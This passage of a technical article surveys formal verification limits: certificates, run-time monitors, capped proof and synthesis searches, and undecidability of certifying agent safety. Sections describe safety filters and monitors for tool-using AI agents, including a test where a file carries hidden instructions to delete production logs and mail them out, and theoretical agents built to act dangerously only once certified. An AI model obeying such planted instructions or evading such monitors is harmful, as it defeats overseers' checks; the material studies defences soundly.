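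This means that proving the two conditions is not enough, and someone has to show separately that the system stays in the box. It does not show that any of the nine certificates is wrong.

A proof may also apply only to an approximation of the real system. For tasks with nonlinear motion, Yang and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a neural network trained to imitate them, because their verifier needs piecewise linear functions. They acknowledge that this learned model differs from real robot dynamics. The certificate holds for the learned model, and transferring it to the robot would require a bound on the difference.

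### The gap around the target

Another VNN-COMP benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns Lyapunov certificates for a drone. Each of its 80 instances covers a ring of states where the Lyapunov function's value lies between two positive limits, which excludes the states closest to the target. Excluding them is convenient because the value can't fall any further at the target, and nearby it may fall by so little that rounding or loose bounds hide the change.

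Suppose the state is a single number x, the target is 0, and the certificate is V = |x|. A verifier checks the ring where 1 < |x| < 10 and finds that every step from there halves x. A system that starts at 8 moves to 4, then 2, then 1, where the checked ring ends. If the controller behaves badly near the target, the next step could take x from 1 to 15, beyond the ring's outer edge, and the check would still pass because it only covers steps that start inside the ring.

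To rule this out, one also has to bound how far a single step from the unchecked middle can reach. If every such step ends below 10, the system can never get beyond 10. It might still never settle. For example, it could jump from 1 to 8, return to 1 in three steps, and repeat this forever. The system would be guaranteed to stay within 10 of the target and to keep coming back to within 1 of it.

The benchmark's rings are chosen at random to test verifiers, so even proofs for all 80 would not certify that the drone is stable.

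### Certificates for agents that use tools

An AI agent built on a language model reads its instructions, calls a tool such as "read file" or "send", reads the result, and calls another. No equations describe how such an agent behaves, and developers may replace the model within months. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) therefore certifies a filter between the agent and its tools instead of the agent itself.

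An engineer first picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent is in a protected directory" or "someone has confirmed the change". These facts form the state. The method uses logs of earlier runs to estimate how each type of tool call changes the state. The filter lists the calls permitted in each state. The certificate is an upper bound on the probability that an agent behind the filter causes harm within T calls. The bound holds for any such agent, with 95% confidence in the tests. T was 16 in one test environment and 10 in the other.

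"Any agent" includes one that is trying to cause harm, because the calculation assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted call. This is why the certificate remains valid when a developer swaps the model. It rests on five assumptions:

- Given the current facts and the next call, nothing earlier in the run affects what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so a run that has caused harm stays marked as harmful.
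- The agent can always stop, and stopping is safe.
- The tools respond in the same way whichever agent calls them.
- The engineer knows every result a call can have, though not how likely each one is.

The guarantee fails if the list omits a possible result, but including an impossible one only makes the filter stricter. The certificate also covers only the harm that the engineer defined. In the file-system test, harm meant things like changing production files without confirmation. If the agent got confirmation and then wrote the wrong data, that would not count as harm.

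Baheri and Wei tested the assumption about earlier history by checking whether the previous state helped predict the next one. It didn't when they used the full set of facts. When they removed the fact that records confirmation, the test found a dependence for four of the seven combinations of state and call that had enough data. They note that such a test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but can't prove that it is adequate.

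### Calls with too few observations

The logs give frequencies, and the true probabilities may differ. If a call has k possible results and the method uses n observations of it, the differences between the true probabilities and the observed frequencies add up to at most

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) ),

where R is the number of combinations of state and call, and δ is the accepted chance of error. The method assumes the worst case, in which it moves β/2 of the probability to the most dangerous result.

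For example, with 96 combinations, two possible results, δ = 0.05, and 4,000 observations without any harm, β/2 is 0.032, so the method still allows a 3.2% chance of harm per call. Over ten such calls, the chance of harm could reach 28%.

The number of observations must be fixed before anyone looks at the logs, since choosing it afterwards would bias the result. If the plan requires 4,000 and the logs contain only 3,999, the method treats the call as completely unknown and assumes that the worst result on the engineer's list always happens. The filter blocks the call if that result can lead to harm, but can permit it without any data if every listed result is harmless.

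In the file-system test, this rule prevented harm that a simpler method allowed. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never took a dangerous route. The simpler method treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero, certified zero risk and blocked nothing. A hostile agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked 4.2% of the combinations, and the hostile agent caused no harm. A filter that blocked every combination seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it blocked 80.2%.

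They then tested seven agents with and without the filter: the scripted one that had produced the logs, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two temperature settings each. In some runs, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and mail them out. The share of harmful runs without the filter ranged from 0% to 84.7% across agents, while none of the 1,050 runs with it ended in harm. The largest model at temperature 0 completed its task in 55.3% of runs both with and without the filter.

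The tasks were short, and longer ones are harder to certify. In Baheri and Wei's analysis, the gap between the certified risk and the true worst-case risk can grow in proportion to the number of calls, T, and shrinks with the square root of the number of logged runs. Keeping the same gap over ten times as many calls may therefore take 100 times as many runs. Small violations of the assumption about history also add up. If earlier events can change the probabilities by a total of η, the risk can rise by as much as Tη/2. With η = 0.01, that is 5 percentage points over ten calls, which was the entire risk budget in the file-system test, and 100 points over 200 calls.

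### How small risks add up

Suppose a certificate limits the risk of harm to 1 in 10,000 at each step. The probability of harm at some point during a run is at most the sum of the risks at its steps. This bound is 1% for a run of 100 steps but reaches 100% at 10,000 steps, where it is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

The true risk could be much lower, depending on how the steps are related:

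| Steps | Nothing known about how steps are related | The limit holds at each step whatever happened before | One hidden defect behind every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.995% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99.995% | 0.01% |

The 100% can be the actual probability of failure. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, yet one is certain to win. Steps can fail in the same way, with each one unlikely to fail but one of them certain to. In the last column, the defect is present from the start with a probability of 0.01%, so a longer run doesn't increase the risk.

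If we don't know how the steps are related, we can guarantee a total failure risk of at most 1% over 10,000 steps only if each step's risk is at most 1 in a million. Risks add up the same way across whole tasks. If a certificate allows a 5% risk per task, the bound for 20 tasks is 100%, so the certificate doesn't limit the risk of at least one failure in the series.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues ran into this problem with a monitor that checks each tool call before the agent makes it (*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, 2026). The monitor tracks the probability that a file contains sensitive data. In their main example, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B, and sends the result to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction has a 10% chance of failing.

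The redacted version of A is sensitive only if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, so the probability that it is sensitive is at most 10%. The merged file is sensitive if either part is, so its probability is at most 10% + 20% = 30%. If the three events were independent, the probability would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 27.2%. A rule that blocks anything at 30% or above would block the file if it used the upper bound, but not if it assumed independence. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the upper bound because independence is often false. For example, a redaction tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again.

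But the bound keeps growing as the agent merges more files. After 100 files that each have a 1% probability of being sensitive, it reaches 100%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method and say that the bound can approach 100% even when the initial probabilities are tiny. The bound is still correct, since the files could be related like the lottery tickets, with exactly one of the 100 being sensitive. Someone who knows that the files are independent can lower the bound to 63%, and someone who knows that they are either all sensitive or all clean can lower it to 1%.

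Better testing of the tools helps only up to a point. Solko-Breslin and colleagues estimate failure rates from trials, with a margin for chance. If a redaction tool never fails in 10,000 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 0.03%. For an agent that merged the redacted versions of 3,339 different sensitive files, the bound would reach 100%.

The experiments don't show how soon this happens in practice. They left out every task with more than 12 input facts and rules so that the monitor could be compared with exact answers, and they used randomly generated probabilities. On these short tasks, the monitor caught every violation and rarely blocked anything unnecessarily. A method that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the violations in a set of shell commands. On a long task, the monitor would err on the side of safety and eventually block every attempt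 to share a file, unless a person approved each one.

### Checking the certificate at run time

Henzinger and colleagues offer a way around both the size of the state space and the fixed horizon. Their monitor verifies a certificate while the system runs, and only for states the system could reach soon, instead of verifying it everywhere in advance.

If a check needs 100 points along each dimension, covering a six-dimensional state space takes a trillion points, while covering a single path of similar length takes about 100. Because the exact path is unknown, the monitor calculates a region that is certain to contain it for the next few seconds and verifies the certificate there.

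The monitor must detect a violation early enough for the vehicle to stop. Suppose it observes the vehicle every 0.1 seconds and the vehicle needs 3 seconds to stop. Each check must cover the next 3.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds covers the time the check takes and the wait until the next one is complete, so if a check fails, the vehicle still has 3 seconds to stop. Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a simulated satellite approaching another spacecraft, where it detected violations with little extra computation.

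Such checks can continue for as long as the system runs without error probabilities adding up, provided that the calculated region really does contain the path. A certificate verified everywhere can show before launch that the satellite will stay safe for the whole approach, whereas the monitor can only ensure a warning a few seconds before the guarantee runs out. The monitor may also give false alarms, because the region includes states that the system will never reach.

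A warning is useful only if there is something safe to do next. A car can brake to a stop, but an aircraft has to stay in the air, so its fallback needs its own guarantee for the rest of the flight. Yang and colleagues describe a filter whose fallback has such a guarantee. The filter lets any controller act as long as the next state stays in the certified region, and otherwise switches to the controller for which they verified the certificate. That fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, but someone has to verify the whole region beforehand, which run-time checking was meant to avoid.

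Run-time checking also depends on what the monitor can observe. A satellite's sensors measure its position and speed again at each check, so earlier uncertainty doesn't build up. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor also runs before every tool call, but it can't detect whether a merged file still contains a name that the redaction tool missed. It has to account for that uncertainty at every later step until someone inspects the file.

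## What does "nothing found" mean when a synthesis or proof search hits its cap?

Synthesis uses a program to find a controller or a barrier certificate, which a verifier can then check. A typical tool proposes a candidate, checks it against the requirement, and uses any failure to choose the next candidate. It stops at a cap on the number of candidates, their size, or the time.

The check covers every case in the requirement, so an accepted candidate has the same guarantee however many proposals came before it. The cap weakens only the conclusion that no suitable candidate exists.

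### Learning from failed candidates

In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) measured how much a search gains by learning from failures. Each program in the experiment combines eight yes-or-no inputs in a tree with seven nodes, each AND, OR or XOR, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 programs. The task is to find the one that matches a hidden table of outputs. A checker compares each candidate with the whole table and, if they differ, returns an input on which the candidate is wrong.

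A blind search that tries the programs in a fixed order needs 1,094 checks on average. A guided search remembers every input the checker returned and skips any candidate that gets one of them wrong. It needs 10.42 checks on average and never needed more than 35. The skipping can't lose the right program, because that program gets every input right. Both searches therefore end at the same answer. (The guided search still does some work on each candidate it skips, so it saves less time than these figures suggest.)

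With a cap of 100 checks, the guided search would have found every target, while the blind search would have found 100 of the 2,187, or less than 5%. If a blind search finds nothing in 100 checks, we learn very little about the target. But if the guided search runs out of candidates, no program in the family matches the table.

That conclusion covers only programs in the family. If the search may change only the four nodes next to the inputs and the other three must stay AND, the family has 81 programs. Lu proves that none of them computes "the first four inputs are all on, or the last four are", because that needs an OR at the top of the tree. Even a better search can't find a program that does unless it is also allowed to change the top node.

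### A cap on the controller's size

Bounded synthesis, a method by Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe, caps the number of states in the controller. It guesses a controller within that cap and checks that it is correct. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) contrasts this with the classic approach, which treats synthesis as a game between the controller and its environment.

Suppose a controller receives one bit per step and must always output the bit it received two steps earlier. It has to remember the last two bits, so it needs four states. A search capped at three states finds nothing, even though raising the cap to four would find the controller. With a delay of ten steps, the controller would need 1,024 states.

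If the controller must instead output the bit that will arrive at the next step, no controller of any size can do it. For both requirements, a search capped at three states gives the correct answer that no controller with at most three states exists. Shortening that answer to "no controller exists" would be wrong for the first requirement, which a larger controller can meet.

The method has another cap inside it, but this one doesn't exclude any correct controllers. The method translates the requirement into an automaton that tracks the controller's behavior and enters a "rejecting" state when something goes wrong. A controller is correct if no run enters rejecting states infinitely often. The solver assigns numbers that count the visits to rejecting states, and it caps them at n × k, where n is the number of controller states and k the number of rejecting states. A run with more visits than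 that must repeat some combination of controller state and rejecting state, so it contains a loop that could repeat forever, and the controller is incorrect. Numbers up to n × k are therefore always enough. *Bounded Cycle Synthesis* (2016) states the resulting theorem that the formula has a solution if and only if a controller with n states meets the requirement, so the qualifier only has to mention n.

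*BoSy* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Tentrup, 2018) presents a tool that starts with a small size limit n and raises it step by step, so the controller it finds is as small as possible. It can also output the controller as a circuit, which a standard model checker can verify separately. If the requirement is impossible, raising n never produces an answer. In theory, searching up to an upper bound on the size of the smallest controller would show whether one exists, but for the usual specification languages that bound is doubly exponential in the length of the requirement.

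A better way to prove that no controller exists is to search for an environment that defeats every controller. For the prediction task, such an environment sends the opposite of whatever the controller just predicted. It needs very little memory and rules out controllers of every size.

A cap on the environment, by contrast, does weaken the guarantee of a controller that the search finds. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) considers controllers that only have to work on inputs made up of an opening and a loop that repeats forever, with a combined length of at most k. With k = 1, the input is the same bit at every step. The impossible prediction task then becomes easy, because the controller can output the bit it just received. This controller is correct for constant inputs but fails as soon as the input changes.

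### Five candidates and forty minutes

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose the Lyapunov and barrier certificates described in the previous section. The model may propose at most five candidates per system, and the whole attempt may take at most 2,400 seconds. Sampling rejects candidates that fail at an easily found state. Automatic solvers then get 30 seconds to settle each condition that the certificate must satisfy. If they don't settle it, the model gets six rounds and 900 seconds per condition to try to write a proof in Lean, a proof assistant with a small core program that checks every step.

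In one example, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it. Solvers proved that the controller respects its limits, that every starting state is inside the circle, and that the unsafe disc is outside it. The last condition, that the system moves inwards whenever it is on the circle, involves a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out. The third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded. The system therefore never leaves the circle, however long it runs, although the tool checked only one candidate.

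LLM2Cert verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems, 63 of them without any feedback. For the other 24 it returned "Unresolved". Cao and colleagues list the last event in each of those runs. Ten ended when a call for a Lean proof timed out or the shared deadline passed, and six never produced a candidate that the tool could read. One stopped because the model's provider limited the rate of requests. None of these events is evidence that the system has no certificate. Three of the 24 runs also contain a confirmed violation of some condition, but each violation refutes only one candidate.

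Results from other tools confirm that "unresolved" often reflects the limits of the search, not a fault in the system. BarrierBench, an earlier benchmark, reported ten systems as unsolved, and LLM2Cert verified eight of them. Other tools verified two systems that LLM2Cert left unresolved, though sometimes under looser conditions than LLM2Cert used.

More time would not necessarily have helped. When Cao and colleagues reran the solvers alone on the 81 successful certificates, the solvers verified 58 with a limit of 30 seconds per condition and 59 with a limit of 900 seconds. The other 22 needed Lean. The type of candidate can matter as much. Jun Liu and Maxwell Fitzsimmons constructed a stable system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so a search restricted to polynomials could run forever on it without success.

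### Stopping with most of the hour left

Rózsa, a program by Georgios Kissas, tries to decide whether one equation about an unknown operation implies another. It searches for a proof and a disproof at the same time. The operation, written *, takes two elements of a set and returns an element of the same set, and need not obey any familiar law. For example, "x * x = x" does not imply "x * y = y * x", because the rule a * b = a on the set {0, 1} satisfies the first equation, but 0 * 1 is 0 and 1 * 0 is 1. To show that an implication holds, Rózsa has to derive the second equation from the first. In either case, it must produce a proof that Lean accepts.

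*Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) reports solving 199 of the 200 problems in the main evaluation of a 2026 competition. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, each problem has either a derivation or a counterexample, so the remaining problem has one of the two, but Rózsa found neither.

Rózsa had an hour for each problem. In Kissas's rerun of the problem it missed, it stopped after 187 seconds with 3,416 seconds left. Rózsa runs a fixed list of searches, each with its own limits, and doesn't go back and raise those limits after finishing the list. In this run, it checked every possible operation on sets of two and three elements and a limited selection on larger sets. One proof search stopped at about 100,000 recorded steps, with 6,644 pairs of equations still to process. Another stopped after 25 seconds, with 50,416 pairs left.

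The 25-second search could never have succeeded. Its goal was to prove the law a * b = b, which would have implied the target equation. Kissas later worked out that the rule a * b = 1 − b on {0, 1} satisfies the given equation but breaks that law. The rule also satisfies the target equation, so it doesn't settle whether the given equation implies the target. Running this search for the unused 57 minutes would therefore have made no difference, and nobody knows whether a different search would have benefited from that time.

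Rózsa can also discard a proof it has found. It rejects anything above 50,000 bytes, or 20,000 by default for counterexamples, and continues with the next search. If no later search finds something short enough, it reports the problem as unsolved even though it had already found an answer. This didn't cause the miss in the main evaluation, where it never completed a proof.

A cap on the size of counterexamples is especially misleading for some of these problems. Kissas assembled 821 implications that are false in general, of which at least 819 are true for every finite set. A search of finite sets will find no counterexample to those 819, however high the cap. Rózsa solved 147 of the 821, all with a single infinite counterexample or its mirror image.

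### When a cap on model size is high enough

By contrast, a search of finite models can settle the question in modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with "necessarily" and "possibly". A model consists of worlds with arrows between them. "Necessarily p" is true at a world if p is true at every world its arrows lead to, and "possibly p" is true if p is true at at least one of them. A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model.

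If a formula has s different subformulas (parts that are themselves formulas, including the whole formula) and is not valid, some model with at most 2ˢ worlds makes it false. This limit is a completeness threshold for the search. The formula "if p then p" has two subformulas, so checking that it holds in every model with up to four worlds proves it valid.

The threshold soon becomes too high to reach. In *GPU-Accelerated Search and Certification of Bounded Indistinguishability in Finite Kripke Semantics*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) checked 5,624 formulas against every arrangement of arrows on up to five worlds. Five worlds allow 2²⁵ (about 34 million) arrangements, but a formula with three subformulas has a threshold of eight worlds, which allow 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion).

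In practice, much smaller models were enough. Of the 5,624 formulas, 5,086 fail in some model with one world, and 536 more fail in some model with two. The remaining two are known to be valid. But Alpay and Başaran also found two short formulas that agree in every model with up to five worlds and disagree in one with six, so checking up to five worlds is not always enough, even for short formulas. Both formulas repeat "necessarily possibly" in front of a statement that is always true, one twice and the other three times.

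We can see why by placing the worlds in a line, with an arrow from each to the next. Working back from the last world, we find that the formula with two repetitions is false one and three steps from the end. The formula with three repetitions is also false five steps from the end, so a line needs six worlds to tell the two apart. With four repetitions, the formula is also false seven steps from the end, so a line needs eight worlds to tell it from the one with three. The required length keeps growing as repetitions are added, so no fixed cap works for the whole series.

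When Alpay and Başaran restrict how the arrows may run, their search leaves hundreds of formulas with neither a countermodel nor a proof of validity. They therefore report these formulas as having "no countermodel through five worlds".

### Programs that act when they find no proof

When a search finds nothing, a tool can return "unknown", but a program that has to choose an action cannot. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a simple version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

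Two of their programs search for proofs of at most k characters:

- **CUPOD(k)** cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.
- **DUPOC(k)** defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

When the search finds nothing, CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.

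The cap can change what a proof-searching program does. CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent defects. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates because no such proof fits in ten characters. CUPOD(1,000,000,000) finds a proof and defects.

For large k, two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, and two copies of CUPOD defect. Both results are surprising, because the opposite seems likely in each case. Each copy of DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that both searches will fail and both copies will defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about the DUPOC pair, there called FairBot. All of them got the answer wrong or gave an invalid argument for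 the right one.

The explanation is a bounded version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Write □ₖ p for "p has a proof of at most k characters". Critch shows that if the system proves

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

where f(k) is a length that grows fast enough, then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

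For DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) = k. The condition follows from the code. If there is a proof of p(k) with at most k characters, the search finds it and the program cooperates, so p(k) is true. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Pick a length g(k) that is much smaller than k but much larger than the number of digits in k. Build a sentence S(k) that is equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
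2. Suppose S(k) does have a proof that short. The system can then prove, at somewhat greater length, that this short proof exists. Together the two proofs give a proof of p(k), which for large k has fewer than k characters.
3. DUPOC's search finds the proof of p(k), so DUPOC cooperates and p(k) is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true. But that is what S(k) says, so we have just proved S(k) for all large k.
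5. That general proof has a fixed length. To apply it to one particular k, we only have to write down k, which takes about as many characters as k has digits. For large k, S(k) therefore has a proof of at most g(k) characters, and by step 4 p(k) is true.

For CUPOD, let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". The code again guarantees that if p(k) has a short enough proof, then p(k) is true, because the program defects when it finds one. The same five steps then show that both copies defect. The argument leads to whichever action needs a proof, regardless of the program's default action.

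The argument depends on the lengths of proofs. The system has to write numbers compactly, as we do with digits. If it wrote k as a row of k strokes, step 5 would fail. A proof that some n-character proof exists must also not be too much longer than n characters. Critch writes E(n) for the length of this proof and requires k to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch thinks it reasonable to expect E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in real systems, which would easily meet this requirement. If E(n) were 2ⁿ, then E(c log₂ k) would be kᶜ, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem gives no value for the threshold, so we can't use it to determine whether k = 1,000 is large enough.

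Two programs with different code can also cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Proofs about longer programs tend to be longer, so each program has to raise its cap with the length of its opponent's code. If E(n) is proportional to n, Critch's conditions allow an increase of slightly more than 6L² characters for an opponent with L characters of code, which is over six million characters when L is 1,000.

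The argument also assumes that the program finds every proof within its cap. Critch and colleagues ensure this by having it try all possible texts in alphabetical order. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, so no real computer could finish. Critch and colleagues expect their results to carry over to practical provers, which search selectively. But a prover like Rózsa can stop before finding a short proof that exists, so the existence of a proof no longer guarantees that the program acts on it. Someone would have to show that such a prover finds the particular proof the argument needs.

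### What a larger cap cannot fix

Some true statements have only very long proofs. Take a proof system that proves nothing false, and consider the sentence "this sentence has no proof of fewer than a trillion characters". A proof that short would make the sentence false, which the system rules out, so the sentence is true. It does have a longer proof, because a proof can go through every shorter text and show that none of them proves the sentence.

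We have just established the sentence in a few lines by assuming that the system proves nothing false, which the system cannot prove about itself. A stronger system that includes this assumption has a short proof of the sentence. Kurt Gödel stated a general result of this kind in 1936. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of length n in a stronger system but no proof of length f(n) or less in the weaker one. So when a search of all proofs up to a given length fails, adding an axiom may help more than raising the cap.

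For some safe programs, no cap is high enough. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. A program must never perform a certain action, and the gatekeeper admits it only if it comes with a certificate that a fixed checking procedure accepts. The certificate can be any length, and the search for it can take any amount of time.

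Suppose a program runs a calculation and performs the forbidden action if the calculation ever stops. The program is safe exactly when the calculation never stops. If every safe program had a certificate, a search with no cap could eventually confirm, for any calculation that runs forever, that it never stops. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules that out, so any sound checking procedure leaves some safe programs without a certificate.

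For any sound set of rules, one can construct a safe program that the rules cannot certify. The program contains a copy of the gatekeeper's rules, searches for a certificate of its own safety, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and perform the action, so the rules would have certified an unsafe program. Sound rules therefore allow no such certificate, and the program is safe because it searches forever. Since the program consists of the rules plus a fixed amount of code, for rules of n bits there is always a safe program of about n bits that they cannot certify. Longer rules can certify that program, but there is another safe program that they cannot.

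*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit by comparing the information in a proof system with the information in the case to be verified. The limit applies to any sound verifier whose "safe" verdicts a program could list one by one, however much computing power the verifier has.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the argument to AI agents that call tools. Their agent runs a tool and, if the tool ever returns a result, runs a dangerous program, so predicting whether the agent is safe means predicting whether the tool stops. They also show that for any certification method that never certifies an unsafe agent, they can construct a safe agent that the method fails to certify. This agent keeps making the same harmless request, spends a little longer at each step checking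 whether the method has certified it, and does something dangerous only if it has. The method therefore never certifies the agent, which stays harmless forever. Anyone who trusts the method can follow this reasoning and add the agent to the list of certified agents by hand, but the extended method then misses a different agent.

These proofs assume that something is unlimited, but real agents have limited memory and time. Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable if there are limits on the agent's context, on the size of the values in it, and on the running time of its tools. The agent must then either stop or repeat an earlier context, so simulating it long enough gives the answer. Removing any one of the three limits makes the problem undecidable again. Even with all three, the simulation can take too long to finish, since a context with 20 entries that each take one of 1,000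 values has 10⁶⁰ possible contents.

The result also assumes that a program can recognise a dangerous request. If "dangerous" means "does the same thing as this known harmful program", no program can recognise every case. Comparing behaviour over a limited number of steps makes the question decidable, but it misses a copy of the harmful program that wastes that many steps before it starts.

Even among agents of this limited kind, a cap on certificate length will almost certainly exclude some safe ones, however good the search is. Franco and Gershenson state that the bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. If every safe agent had a short, quickly checked certificate, all of those problems would have short, quickly checked solutions too, which few experts believe.

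A time limit on the program itself has a similar drawback. Pérez-Acle shows that if the rule covers only a program's first T steps, a gatekeeper can always decide whether the program complies by running it for T steps. But any gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly that long on some programs.

These theorems all concern methods that must work for every program or every agent. They don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent is safe, and the cases that cause trouble may be rare. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs built to cause it and was not typical of the rest. A gatekeeper can also do its job without recognising every safe program, as long as it has a checkable list that includes the programs it must admit and none that it must refuse. If an assistant submits a safe program that isn't on the list, the gatekeeper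 can reject it and ask for a version that is easier to check, such as one in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of passes.

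## How should a certificate state the limits of its search?

A search limit mainly misleads people who see the verdict without being told the limit. That information can get lost at several points between the engineer who sets the limit and the manager who relies on the verdict.

Suppose an engineer runs CBMC on 40 functions that handle network messages. The loop limit is 10, which allows nine passes, and the check for unfinished loops is off. Nine passes are always enough for 28 of the functions, but in the other 12 some messages need more, and CBMC ignores the runs that handle those messages.

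| Where the result appears | Text | What a reader can learn about the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | `--unwind 10 --no-unwinding-assertions` | its value, but not which functions it affected |
| Last line of CBMC's output | "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" | nothing |
| Project dashboard | "100% of checks passed" | nothing |
| Memo to the manager | "Our message handling has no memory errors" | nothing |

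The memo claims more than the checks established. An accurate version would be only a little longer: "28 functions have no memory errors, and the other 12 have none on messages that need at most nine passes through any loop." But writing it would require running all 40 functions again, because with the check off, CBMC doesn't record which ones went over the limit.

Dataset labels can lose their qualifiers too, as when someone shortens a FormAI label to "not vulnerable". A percentage can also combine different outcomes. Certified accuracy, for example, counts a timeout the same as a counterexample.

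Combining results loses more information. If one check covers a property for runs of up to 50 steps and another covers a second property for runs of up to 10, together they establish both properties only for runs of up to 10 steps. A summary that lists both as "verified" usually omits the two numbers, so the reader can't work out this limit.

### Certificates in plain language

In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained a small neural network to explain certificates to compliance staff at a bank. The certificates describe workflows with 207 named states, such as "SanctionsScreening". One of the paper's sample explanations begins "Property 'the property' is safe up to depth 11", where "the property" is a placeholder. It then lists six states and reports that the search found no counterexample.

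This sentence keeps the qualifier, but a compliance officer may not know that "depth" means a number of steps. "No case breaks this rule in its first 11 steps, and we have not checked later steps" would be clearer.

Rodriguez and colleagues test whether an explanation is faithful by trying to rebuild the certificate from it:

1. The first network writes an explanation of the certificate.
2. A second network sees only the explanation and reconstructs the certificate.
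3. An ordinary program compares the two certificates fact by fact.

They call an explanation "sound" if the reconstruction contains no fact missing from the original. Of the explanations for 420 test certificates, 90.0% were sound. They also tried four general-purpose language models in all 16 pairings of writer and reader, and the best pairing reached 76.1%. The comparison favours the small network, which could use 37 settings for generating text, while each pairing had one attempt per certificate. With its best single setting, the small network scored 61.7%.

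The test penalises wrong facts but not missing ones, so an explanation can omit the search limit and still count as sound. If an explanation leaves out "up to depth 11" and the second network leaves the depth blank, the reconstruction contains no wrong fact. Only a separate coverage score drops. For a certificate consisting of six states and a depth, it drops from seven facts out of seven to six.

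All 35 explanations of bounded "no counterexample" results passed the test, but this doesn't show that all 35 gave the right depth. Although the paper includes depth among the facts to compare, it describes the second network's output as state names and special symbols, so it is unclear how that network would write the number 11.

The test can also miss faulty reasoning. In another sample explanation, the verdict is that a property "does not hold" because a step leads out of a proposed invariant. Such a step rules out only that invariant, and the property may still be true, so the verdict should be "unknown". The comparison can't detect this mistake because the explanation names the right states and step. A stricter test would reject any explanation that omits the qualifier or changes the verdict, even if the rest is accurate.

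### Returning a condition

Translation can preserve a qualifier only if the tool has recorded it. In *Conditional Model Checking*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) propose that a verifier always return a condition, Ψ, instead of a one-word verdict. The program meets its requirement as long as it stays in states that satisfy Ψ. If the verifier proves the program safe without restriction, Ψ is "true".

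Their example, slightly shortened here, has two branches:

```
if (p) {
    for (i = 0; i < 1000000; i++);
    assert(i >= 1000000);
} else {
    x = 5;  y = 6;
    r = x * y;
    assert(r >= x);      /* line 13 in the original */
}
```

The first analysis reasons with general conditions such as "i is at least 1,000,000", so it can prove the first assertion without following the loop a million times. However, it treats multiplication as an unknown operation and can't prove the second assertion. A conventional verifier would give up on the whole program at this point. A conditional one returns

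(pc = 13) ⇒ (r ≥ x),

where pc is the line the program has reached. This means that the program is safe provided that r is at least x whenever the program reaches line 13.

A second analysis takes this condition as input. It tracks actual values, so it calculates that r is 30 and confirms that this is at least 5. On its own, it would have to follow the loop a million times, but the condition lets it skip that branch. Together the two analyses prove the program safe, which neither could do alone.

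The same method works when time runs out. The verifier lists the states it has reached but not yet explored, and adds a condition that excludes each of them. It has to stop slightly before the time limit, because it can't write anything once the operating system kills it. For a loop limit, the condition is that no loop runs more than k times. Beyer and colleagues note that bounded model checking becomes sound once its output includes this condition.

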